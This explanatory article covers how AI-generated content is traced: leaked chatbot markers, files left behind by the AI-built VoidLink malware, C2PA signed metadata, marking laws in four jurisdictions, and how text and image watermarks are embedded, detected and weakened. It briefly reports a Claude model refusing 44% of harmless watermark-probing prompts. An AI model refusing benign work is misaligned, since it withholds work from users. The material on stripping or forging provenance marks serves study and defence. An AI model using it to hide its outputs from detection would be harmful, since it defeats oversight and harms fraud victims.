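The invented studies already suggested that somebody had used a chatbot, but many chatbots invent studies. The marker narrowed the source to OpenAI. The Post's article calls it "a definitive sign" of research collected with AI. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) is more cautious and says only that ChatGPT users have reported seeing the string in their output. The Post's conclusion is reasonable for the footnotes that contained the marker, because a person has little reason to type "oaicite" into a web address. But only some of the report's 522 footnotes had the marker, and its presence in those is no evidence of who or what wrote the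 rest.

OpenAI could not have used the marker to look up an account either. The word "oaicite" only has to mark where a citation belongs, so it can be the same for everyone, unlike an API key, which differs between customers so that the provider knows whom to bill. OpenAI might have had more success searching for the title of an invented study, such as "Overprescribing of Oral Corticosteroids for Children With Asthma", if it had kept the conversation.

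It is also unclear how the marker reached the report. A staff member may have pasted it from ChatGPT, or may have copied a reference from a colleague's memo without knowing that a chatbot had supplied it. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and sent a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero's outlet, PolitiFact.

Two markers disappeared from the White House's copy of the report on the day of the Post's article, one between 1 p.m. and 2:30 p.m. and the other, attached to a story about baby formula, that evening. By the next morning, a reader would have needed an archived copy to see what the reporters had seen.

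### Files left by coding assistants

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux computers that can explore cloud systems and hide itself on them. Researchers at the security company Check Point first thought a coordinated team had written it, because the code was well organised. They then found that the developer had left a directory on a server open to the internet.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes the server's contents, which included source code, planning documents and helper files from TRAE, a code editor with an AI assistant. TRAE creates the helper files automatically, and they preserve important parts of the user's instructions. The developer had apparently copied them to the server with the code.

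A plan dated 27 November 2025 set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, but a test report from 4 December showed that the program already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The researchers concluded that an AI model had drawn up the plan and written nearly all the code, probably for a single developer. They tested this by giving the same specifications to TRAE, which gradually produced code resembling VoidLink's in structure and content. This shows that the documents were detailed enough for a model to build the program from them. The recovered source code followed the documents' coding rules very closely.

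The helper files identify a product, TRAE, and therefore its maker, ByteDance, but not the model running inside the editor. The developer used TRAE SOLO, a paid version, so ByteDance may have account and payment records, and the instructions in the files would be distinctive text to search for. Check Point does not report that anyone has done this. The documents were in Chinese, and CTech reports an assessment that the developer probably had ties to China, but this does not identify a person.

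Even the number of people involved is not certain. In January Check Point wrote that one individual was "likely" responsible, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) omits that word. The speed of the work and the fictional teams make a lone developer plausible, but they don't rule out two people sharing an account.

None of this evidence came from the malware that a victim would have found. According to the digest, the AI's involvement was invisible until the developer made an unrelated security mistake. The VoidLink files therefore differ from the Melissa GUID, which was embedded in the document that spread the virus.

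In the February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the AI app builder Lovable as the tool used to build COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange. The group based this on a software component named "lovableSupabase" and on images that the phishing pages loaded from Lovable's website. The component's name probably appears in many Lovable projects, so it identifies only the product. An image address might help identify the user, since Lovable may have a record of who uploaded the image.

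With high confidence, Google linked part of the COINBAIT activity to a criminal group it calls UNC5356. It based this link on shared infrastructure and web domains already attributed to the group, not on the Lovable traces. There is also some evidence that several groups obtained the kit as a service. If so, the account that built it might belong to a supplier who had never contacted a victim.

Sometimes the only trace of a model is its writing style. CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, contains comments explaining that certain blocks of code do nothing. Google's May edition concludes that the attackers probably asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the malicious parts and left its explanations in place. The same edition describes a criminal group's script for bypassing two-factor authentication, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented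 severity score. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from these features, with high confidence, that the criminals had used an AI model. It could not identify the model but did not believe it was Gemini. The edition does not explain why, though Google could have searched its own logs, which an outside investigator could not do.

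## Signed metadata and the identifiers that laws require

Malware authors leave keys and prompts behind by accident, and a careful author can avoid most of these traces. AI companies tag their output on purpose, and laws increasingly require them to. The marking rules of the European Union and California both take effect on 2 August 2026, and China and India already had their own rules. Deliberate tags can be much harder to alter unnoticed than a Word GUID, and they usually identify the company behind the model. What else they reveal depends on what that company includes in them.

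### What a manifest contains

Several large AI companies use an open standard for signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Metadata in this format is called Content Credentials. In 2024 Information Age described the standard as an initiative led by Adobe and Microsoft, and reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had just announced steps to support it. Camera manufacturers and news organisations also use it to certify where their photographs come from.

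The metadata comes in a unit called a manifest, which is normally stored inside the file. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a particular camera took the picture or that somebody later cropped it. The claim gathers the assertions into one object, and the claim signature is a digital signature on that object. The program or device that assembles the manifest signs the claim on behalf of whoever owns the signing credential, so the signature may name a company even if an app on somebody's phone produced it.

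One of the assertions, the *hard binding*, contains a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to one exact sequence of bytes. The hash excludes the part of the file that holds the manifest, because a file cannot contain a hash of all its own contents. According to ImgKey, a site that explains the standard, the claim then lists a hash of each assertion. The signature covers the claim.

Suppose someone repaints the sign over the door in the bakery picture. The file's bytes no longer match the hard binding. If the forger updates the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If the forger also updates the claim, the signature becomes invalid, and the forger needs the signer's private key to make a new signature as the same signer.

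The forger could sign the altered manifest with a different key instead. Anyone can create a key and a certificate (the file that records whom a key belongs to) that names a famous company. Checking software therefore also looks at who issued the certificate, and accepts it if the issuer is on the C2PA Trust List. ImgKey notes that the specification doesn't define who counts as a trusted signer and leaves that to the list. An accepted certificate identifies the signer but doesn't show that the manifest's assertions are true.

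A manifest can name a person, but it doesn't have to. An extension to the standard, CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add a statement about their relationship to the file, with a signature independent of the one on the claim. A manifest could then show both that a company's model generated an illustration and that a particular designer vouches for it. This statement is useful to people who want credit for their work, but a fraudster would leave it out.

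### One image from generation to verification

Suppose the greeting-card app in the bakery case gets its pictures from OpenAI's API. The app sends the user's request to OpenAI under the developer's API key, and OpenAI's model generates the picture. OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and an invisible watermark called SynthID to images produced this way. It has to add the watermark before finalizing the manifest, because the watermark changes the pixels and adding it later would break the hard binding. OpenAI then signs the manifest and returns the file to the app.

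An investigator who later downloads the picture can upload it to OpenAI's public verification page or send it to an automated checking service. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's documentation for that service, gives a sample result in which the issuer is "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model is "gpt-image", the generation time is 18:34:12 Universal Time on 27 July 2026, and the manifest's validation state is "trusted". A manifest can also be "valid", which in C2PA's terms means that the hashes and signature are correct but the signer's certificate doesn't trace back to the trust list. Otherwise, the manifest may be invalid or missing.

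The issuer field identifies the provider. The model field contains "gpt-image" without a version number, so it identifies only a family of models. OpenAI has offered at least gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. The time is precise to the second, which narrows a search of the provider's records considerably but doesn't single out one picture, since a popular service may well generate many in the same second.

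Two other parts of a manifest are specific to a single output. The hash in the hard binding matches only that file, and the manifest's label contains a randomly generated GUID. Unlike the number in Word 97, this GUID contains no time or network card address, so it can't reveal anything about a computer. The sample result includes neither the hash nor the GUID, but an investigator can read both from the file with other C2PA software. They help to find an account only if OpenAI has stored them with that account.

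The result contains no information about the greeting-card app. OpenAI states that its signals include no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt, and it tells developers not to infer an account or an individual creator from a result. From the file alone, the investigator can therefore identify only the provider, the family of models and the time to the second, and has to ask OpenAI for anything more specific.

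The app's developer could close part of this gap. OpenAI advises customers to preserve existing metadata and to include Content Credentials in the files they produce themselves. If the app signed its cards under its own name, anyone could identify the deployment without OpenAI's help. When a manifest comes from a third party, OpenAI's service reports that it did not detect OpenAI's credentials, but the issuer field can still contain the third party's name. An investigator who read only "not detected" would miss that name, which is the most useful one in the file.

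### Recovering a detached manifest

A manifest stored in a file's metadata is lost if a platform removes the metadata. C2PA therefore allows a second kind of link between a manifest and a picture, called a *soft binding*, which is either an identifier in a watermark or a perceptual fingerprint (also called a perceptual hash). ImgKey describes this link as tolerant, unlike the exact hash, which it calls fragile.

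The provider can hide an identifier in a picture's pixels as a watermark and store a copy of the manifest under that identifier in an online repository. If a social media platform then compresses the picture and discards its metadata, an investigator can read the identifier from the watermark and use it to retrieve the manifest. The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the manifest.

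However, the hard binding now fails because compression has changed the file's bytes. The signature shows that the recovered manifest is genuine, but only the watermark connects it to this picture. If somebody copied the watermark into a different picture, the lookup would return the same genuine manifest. An investigator would do well to compare the picture with the manifest's thumbnail, if it has one.

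An investigator can compute a fingerprint from the picture itself and search the repository for the closest match, so the method works even on images that never had a watermark. But if two users of the greeting-card app asked for a burnt-out bakery on the same afternoon, the closest match could be the manifest of the wrong user's picture.

A watermark can lead back to a manifest only if it holds an identifier, and many don't. OpenAI describes SynthID as a fallback, not as a pointer to a stored manifest. If a file has lost its metadata, the watermark may still show that the content passed through OpenAI's tools. The company's checking service has fields for a watermarked file's model and generation time, which it fills in "when available", but both are empty in the published examples. To fill them for a file without metadata, OpenAI would need a watermark that holds more than a yes or no,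 or some record that the watermark leads to.

### What the largest providers attach

OpenAI's tags differ by medium. Images have both Content Credentials and SynthID, audio has only SynthID, and PDFs exported from supported tools have Content Credentials. ChatGPT's text has a watermark called textGrain, but only in the EU. OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

Customers decide whether text from the programming interface carries a watermark. They can switch it on for one project or their whole organisation, and choose which models it applies to. This leaves a large gap in tracing, since a customer who generates phishing emails has no reason to switch it on. Anthropic's approach is stricter on this point, because supported Claude models also mark text that customers get through the programming interface.

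Two pictures from the same model could have different tags if their makers bought access from different companies. OpenAI's models are also available on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where watermark coverage varies by model and medium. OpenAI refers customers to Microsoft for the details.

Different companies can use the same watermarking technique, so its name does not identify the provider. Google DeepMind developed SynthID, and OpenAI now uses it as well. OpenAI says in its announcement that its verification tool looks for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI. An investigator who suspects that a picture has a SynthID watermark may therefore have to try more than one company's detector.

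Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the marking section of the EU's code of practice, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). Signatories commit to combining signed metadata with a watermark in most images, audio and video. These requirements are a minimum, and the GUIDs that Li found in images from Microsoft's Paint and Photos programs are far more specific than anything in them.

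Adobe is not on the Commission's list, although it was one of the companies that led the C2PA effort. Its image generator, Firefly, followed the standard from its launch in 2023, according to Digiday. In the same article, Andy Parsons of the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative says companies that make models wanted the standard so they could disclose which model somebody had used and find out whether their own model had produced a given picture. Current tags suit both purposes fairly well, but neither involves identifying the customer.

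### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, 2024) applies to publicly accessible AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), added duties for other companies and, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill, moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires providers to put a "latent disclosure", a hidden tag, into the images, video and audio that their systems create. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the tag must give the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and "a unique identifier", either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The requirement does not cover text, so a phishing email needs no tag. LexBlog, a site for lawyers'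 articles, points out that the legislature removed the word "text" from the operative provisions.

The unique identifier seems the most promising item for tracing, but the list doesn't specify what it must identify. A new random number for every picture would fit the wording without identifying the customer.

Providers must also offer a free detection tool. According to the trade site TechInformed, the tool has to report information about the system but withhold personal provenance data. If a provider used identifiers that anyone could link to a particular user, the tool would presumably have to withhold them too.

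The greeting-card app probably has too few users for the Act to apply to it directly. Its developer would still have contractual obligations, because the Act requires providers to impose transparency terms on companies that license their systems. From 1 January 2027, platforms that host AI systems must not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required tags, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). These provisions make it more likely that a card has a tag, but the tag can still contain the name of the company behind the underlying system.

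China's labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. A company that offers an AI service must write a hidden label into each file's metadata. The label contains a statement that the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, but text copied out of its file loses the label.

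The Chinese label may narrow down the deployment more than the Californian tag does, because the company that provides the service to the public must add it. For the greeting cards, that would probably be the app's developer. If that developer ran five apps, the company code alone might not show which one had produced the picture.

Online platforms that recognise AI-generated content must add their own name or code and their own content number. In the bakery case, the platform's number could be more useful than the producer's, because it might lead to the account that posted the picture with the appeal for money. The producer's number might lead to the author of the short story, who had done nothing wrong.

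According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries, which are companies that receive, store or send information on behalf of others, on 10 February 2026. The amendments took effect ten days later and cover images, video and audio. According to the Indian law firm JSA (2026), lawful synthetic content must, as far as technically feasible, have permanent metadata or another technical mark with a unique identifier for the "computer resource" that created or modified it.

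According to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the computer resource is the intermediary's own. The identifier therefore relates to the company's systems, whereas the number in a Word document related to the user's computer. Indian law defines a computer resource broadly enough to include a single machine, a network or a piece of software. If a company gave each of its apps an identifier, the tag would identify a deployment. But the company might give one identifier to its whole image service, or a separate one to every server. Knowing which server generated a picture would help very little in finding the person who requested it.

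### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make that content detectable. The mark has to contain very little information. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

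The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way of complying. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate in July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Under the code, providers must sign and time-stamp metadata that records whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages them to add the company's name, the system's name and the time of generation. The model's identifier and version number are also optional.

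The signature will often reveal more than the required statement does. IPTC (2026), the news industry's metadata body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, and a trusted C2PA signature identifies the signer. But the signer may not be the company that offered the AI system, because the code allows providers to rely on marks from the model's maker or a specialist firm.

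This matters for apps built on somebody else's model, because Article 50 applies to AI systems but not expressly to the models inside them. The developer of the greeting-card app would therefore probably be legally responsible for marking the cards. It could rely on a mark that OpenAI had already added, but the tag would name OpenAI rather than the developer.

The code lists Word documents among the formats that can hold metadata, so a Word file exported by a signatory's system needs signed metadata as well as a watermark in the text. Text outside a file needs only the watermark, and very short passages need no mark. AI-written Word documents therefore have hidden tags again, 27 years after Microsoft withdrew the GUID, but the required tag records that an AI system was involved, not which computer was used.

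In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. Under the code, signatories should similarly leave privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the extra metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. Account numbers in a provider's marks would be hard to reconcile with either document, though the provider could still hold account records for another purpose, such as billing.

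Logging is also optional under the code. A provider may keep copies or fingerprints of its outputs to recognise them later, but it must limit these logs to the outputs and give users control over what it stores and for how long. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A company could therefore follow the code in full and have no record linking a marked picture to the prompt that produced it.

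The rules on detection will probably help investigators more. Signatories must give law enforcement, journalists, researchers and several other groups free and unlimited access to their detection tools, although they may vet people who want to check text watermarks. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result, which includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. This would make it much easier for investigators to show later what they found, even if the original post has disappeared.

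IPTC points out that fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each company's system in turn. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can share a detector, adopt a common way of passing on requests, or add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use. Because many detectors each belong to a single company, a signpost could reveal the likely provider before anyone runs a detector.

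### Deployments and accounts

The four sets of rules differ more in how precisely the tag identifies a source than in the media they cover.

| Rules | What the hidden tag must contain | Narrowest source it identifies | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | A single output, if each has its own identifier | Images, video, audio |
| China | AI label, service provider's name or code, content number | A single output of a named company | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
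| India | Unique identifier for the company's computer resource | Possibly a deployment | Images, video, audio |
| EU | Mark showing that content is AI-generated or manipulated | None, though a signature usually adds a company | Text, images, audio, video |

None of the rules in the table requires an account name or number. A Californian or Chinese identifier may be specific to a single picture, which is narrower than an account, but only the issuing company's records can link it to the account. India's rules are the only ones that might require a tag for a deployment, and their wording lets companies choose something broader.

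A good argument for keeping account numbers out of tags is that, once one picture appeared under its maker's name, anyone could use the number to recognise that person's anonymous pictures. Simon described the same problem for Word users in 1999. If each picture has a new random number instead, outsiders cannot link them, but the company can still look up the account if it has kept the record. The drawback is that a victim then depends entirely on the company's records and its willingness to search them.

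The argument is weaker for deployments, because a business that offers an app to the public has less reason to remain anonymous than the app's users do. The EU already expects something similar of AI agents that deal with people. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers must design these agents to disclose that they are AI systems and on whose behalf they are acting. If an agent works as intended, the person dealing with it learns who sent it. But the agent discloses this during the interaction, and the guidelines don't require it to include the same information in the files it produces.

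Much of the harmful output that investigators traced through keys and prompts needs no mark under the EU rules. The guidelines exclude source code, including comments in the code, communication between machines that no person is meant to see, and an agent's web requests and browser actions. The code that PROMPTFLUX obtained from Gemini would therefore need no mark, and neither would the traffic of an agent that broke into another company's systems.

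## How a watermark is embedded and detected

Text outside a file has nowhere to hold a signed manifest, so a watermark is usually the only deliberate tag it can carry. The watermark is a preference for certain words, too slight for a reader to notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described an early method simple enough to work through by hand. Companies now use other methods, but their detectors rely on much the same arithmetic.

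### The green-list method

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and it then draws one token at random. The watermark changes the scores just before the draw:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
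2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is called γ (gamma), and might be a quarter.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

The simplest version in the paper seeds the generator with only the previous token, so anyone who knows the software can recreate the lists. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the keyed form used here.

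Suppose the fraudster in the bakery case asks a chatbot to write the appeal for money. After "The fire left our ovens badly", the model might be equally likely to write "damaged" or "burnt". If "damaged" is green, "burnt" is red and δ is 2, the probability of "damaged" rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "burnt" may be green elsewhere. No word is favoured throughout the text, so a reader sees nothing odd.

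Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered banning red tokens, which would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". Adding δ avoids this problem, because a token with a probability of 99.9% keeps a probability above 99% even when it is red.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A person who writes without the key will pick green tokens only by luck, at a rate of about γ. The detector then computes how far the count lies above that rate, in standard deviations:

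z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. If the appeal has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25, about 50 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 green tokens, z is (90 − 50)/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts of that length would have that many.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which about one unmarked text in 30,000 should exceed. The appeal would need at least 75 green tokens to reach it. In their test on 200-token passages from a small open model, with γ at 0.5, 98.4% of the marked passages passed this threshold. In most of the failures, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing a human text it had memorised.

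The formula assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others, which isn't true of repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name 30 times gains 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Detectors can correct for this by counting each such pair only once.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Green lists make some words more likely than the model would, which can affect the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, is designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

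In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) explains that the procedure works like a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. The software has a secret key for each round. For every candidate, it combines each key with the preceding tokens and the candidate, then reduces each result to one bit, 0 or 1.

With three keys, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own distribution, possibly including repeats of the same token. It then compares them in pairs. In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and the software breaks ties at random. The second round uses the second bit, and the final uses the third. The winner becomes the next token.

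The simplest tournament has one key and two candidates. If "damaged" and "burnt" are again equally likely, with a bit of 1 for "damaged" and 0 for "burnt", then "burnt" wins only if both draws produce it. That happens a quarter of the time, so "damaged" wins 75% of the time. Another key could reverse the bits, and averaged over all possible keys, each word still appears half the time. A word to which the model assigns a very low probability rarely enters the tournament.

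To detect the mark, the provider recomputes the bits for every token in the text and averages them. The average should be close to one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text. Desyatirikov's experiments on an open model used nine keys, which would give 1,800 bits for a 200-token appeal. If 990 of them were 1 instead of the expected 900, the average would be 0.55. That is a small excess, but it is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. (Anthropic has not published the settings it uses for Claude.)

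When the same preceding tokens recur in an answer, SynthID-Text draws the next token without the watermark. Otherwise the watermark would favor the same next tokens each time, which would shift the text's overall distribution.

According to Anthropic, Google served marked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Mistral, a French AI company, compares this family of methods to replacing coin tosses with a secret list of pseudorandom numbers. The results look like ordinary tosses, but anyone with the list can check whether a sequence matches it. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, Mistral points out that a fair coin would match a given sequence of 12 tosses only about once in 4,000 attempts.

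With a fixed list, the same prompt may keep producing similar answers, so Mistral's method picks one of several sets of keys at random for each request. OpenAI's textGrain instead limits how much randomness the watermark may use up. In 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in China Science Daily, the first author of the textGrain paper gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the choice is less random under any one key.

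### Short, factual and exact text

Suppose the fraudster also sends a text message of 20 tokens, and 45% of them are green, as in the appeal. That is nine green tokens, compared with the five expected by chance. Here z is only about 2.1, and roughly one in 25 unmarked messages of this length would have nine or more green tokens. For a given proportion of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long has twice the z.

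OpenAI's results also show that watermarks are harder to detect in shorter passages. With a target of one false alarm in 100 unmarked texts, textGrain's detector found about 95% of marked 400-token passages on psychology but only about 80% of 200-token ones, according to 樊. That target is far more lenient than the one in 30,000 used by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and the detector would miss more marked passages at a stricter setting.

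Longer text doesn't help detection much if the model has no real choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence gives the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is low when the preceding text largely determines what follows, as in a well-known quotation, a mathematical derivation or a standard loop in a program.

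Such text is also difficult because a person and a model would probably write the same loop, character for character, so even a perfect record of the text would not show which of them wrote it.

Watermarks are of limited use for tracing malware. Anthropic says that code generally carries less watermarking than other text because changing a term could break the program, but that comments leave some freedom. A watermark could survive in the explanatory comments in the CANFAIL malware, if the model that wrote them had one. Code that malware requests and runs immediately might have no comments to watermark.

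Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark. If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, Claude chooses only the corrected words, which may be too few for a detector to find the watermark. Translation leaves more room because Claude chooses every word.

### Images and audio

The watermark in a picture is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, and a video can carry such a pattern in its frames. In an audio recording, the watermark is a change to the waveform that listeners can't hear. A picture has much more room for a watermark than a short email does, because it has millions of pixels whose exact values hardly matter to a viewer.

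A company can add the mark after the model has generated a picture. A common design uses two neural networks that engineers train together, one to make small changes to the picture and the other to recognise them. The engineers also train the second network to find the mark in compressed and cropped copies. This approach works with any generator, and with ordinary photographs. Microsoft's Paint also adds its GUID after generation.

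Alternatively, the company can build the mark into the generator. Many image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The company can hide a pattern in the starting noise, and a detector can run the process approximately in reverse to look for it. The company can also retrain the last part of the model, which produces the pixels, so that every image it produces has the mark.

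Whether a watermark is added in a separate step or built into the model's parameters matters most when people run the model on their own computers. They can leave out a separate step, but a mark in the parameters comes with every copy of the model. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for text in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*. Some methods bias the choice of tokens during generation, others replace words with synonyms in a finished text, and a few train the mark into the model. They warn that further training can weaken a mark that was trained into the model.

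Detecting a watermark in an image usually gives a less exact probability than counting green tokens. A neural network produces a score, and the company has to choose a threshold by running the detector on many pictures it knows have no watermark.

### Companies with watermarks and access to their detectors

Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that text watermarks were not ready for deployment. They noted that OpenAI had built one for ChatGPT but decided against using it. The EU's marking duty made text watermarks common within about a year.

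| Company | What carries a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio; Gemini's text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | Images and audio; ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text if the customer opts in | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and institutions, for text |
| Anthropic | Text from current Claude models | Approved organisations |

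Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) reports that it checks images, video and audio, and also recognises marked media from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Apple's models are due to follow "soon", according to Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026). Google says more than 180 billion items already carry the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The donor in the bakery case could therefore check the photograph for free, and would need fewer separate tools than before.

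OpenAI began marking audio in July 2026. On 5 October, Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the company would introduce a watermark for eligible text in the EU "over the next few weeks". Text that ChatGPT wrote before the watermark was introduced does not contain it, so even a perfect detector would not find one.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's list of marked models ran from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. But six of the older models may not mark text reliably if the customer changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Customers who use the programming interface can change these settings with a single line of code.

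The donor could not check the written appeal in the same way. Anthropic limits its text detector to the kinds of organisation that the EU code requires it to serve and some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. The donor would have to persuade one of these organisations to run the check, and would need to know which AI companies to ask about.

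Providers have a reason to keep a text detector's key secret, since anyone who had it could forge the watermark. Phan and colleagues point out that outsiders must then trust the provider about the result. They describe newer methods that could let a provider prove it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key.

A detector also needs the settings that were in use when the text was generated. If a provider changes its keys every year, checking a three-year-old email requires the key from three years ago, and perhaps the old rules for splitting text into tokens, so someone has to keep both.

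### Looking for a watermark without the key

Outsiders can try to detect a watermark by sending a model many similar prompts. In September 2026, Desyatirikov did this with Claude, using prompts that asked it to complete a sentence with one of four fruits. Each sentence had one of ten openings and, just before the fruit, one of nine contexts, such as a string of digits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should push the choice in the same direction after the same digits, whatever the opening.

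Ten early versions of the test found no watermark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic stated that the model was watermarked. Experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. SynthID-Text does not apply its watermark where a context repeats, so if the software counts words in the prompt as earlier occurrences, the watermark is off exactly where the test measures it.

A redesigned test used 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. How often Fable chose its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark later varied by 59 points on the same kind of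 test.

The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked. On identical prompts and with no refusals, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47, and the pattern resembled Fable's. An ordinary bias toward certain digits would be unlikely to appear in an existing model within two months. But Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change, which remains unexplained.

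Because this kind of test needs thousands of new answers from a model, it can help check a company's statement that the model is watermarked, but it can't show whether a particular email came from that model. An investigator needs the detector to show that.

### One key for many customers

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classes the green-list method as a "zero-bit" watermark, meaning it carries no payload. The key and the lists are the same for every customer, so the fraudster's appeal and an honest baker's advertisement, written with the same model in another firm's app, would both test positive in the same way.

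A positive result means that a system with the watermark key probably produced at least part of the content, unless somebody forged the mark. The key normally belongs to one provider, so the result identifies a company. In an example from GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), the verdict on a video of a raccoon states that it "was made with Google AI" but does not identify the model, app or account.

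The watermark may not even identify which model wrote a text. Desyatirikov measured patterns on Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 that were similar enough to suggest that these models share keys. If they do, Anthropic's detector could not tell their texts apart by the watermark alone.

A negative result shows even less than a positive one, since a text without Anthropic's watermark could have come from Gemini or ChatGPT. To identify an app or an account from the content itself, a provider would have to give each one its own key or embed an identifying payload in the watermark.

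## How a watermark could name one deployment

A provider can tell its customers' apps apart by giving each one its own watermark key, or by using a single key for all of them and hiding a different number in each app's output. Both methods could also identify individual accounts, but a provider has far more accounts than apps, and each extra candidate adds another chance of matching an innocent party by accident.

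### A separate key for each deployment

Suppose the fraudster wrote the appeal for the bakery in a small company's writing app, and the provider had given that app its own key for the green-list method. The provider would run the usual detection test once for each key it had issued. With the app's key, the detector would count 90 green tokens out of 200. With any other key, the green lists would be unrelated to the text, so it would count about 50, as it does for human writing.

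*MarkTune* (2025) describes a way to train a watermark into a model's parameters and tests whether different watermark keys interfere with one another. The researchers generated text with one key and checked it with ten others, using a threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Each wrong key flagged about 1% of the texts, which is no more than chance. A company that supplies customers with private copies of a model could therefore put a different key in each copy. *SoK: On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking in the Era of Gen-AI* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which a provider fine-tunes a separate version of the model for each user. Neither approach helps with a model that anyone can download, because everybody gets the same file.

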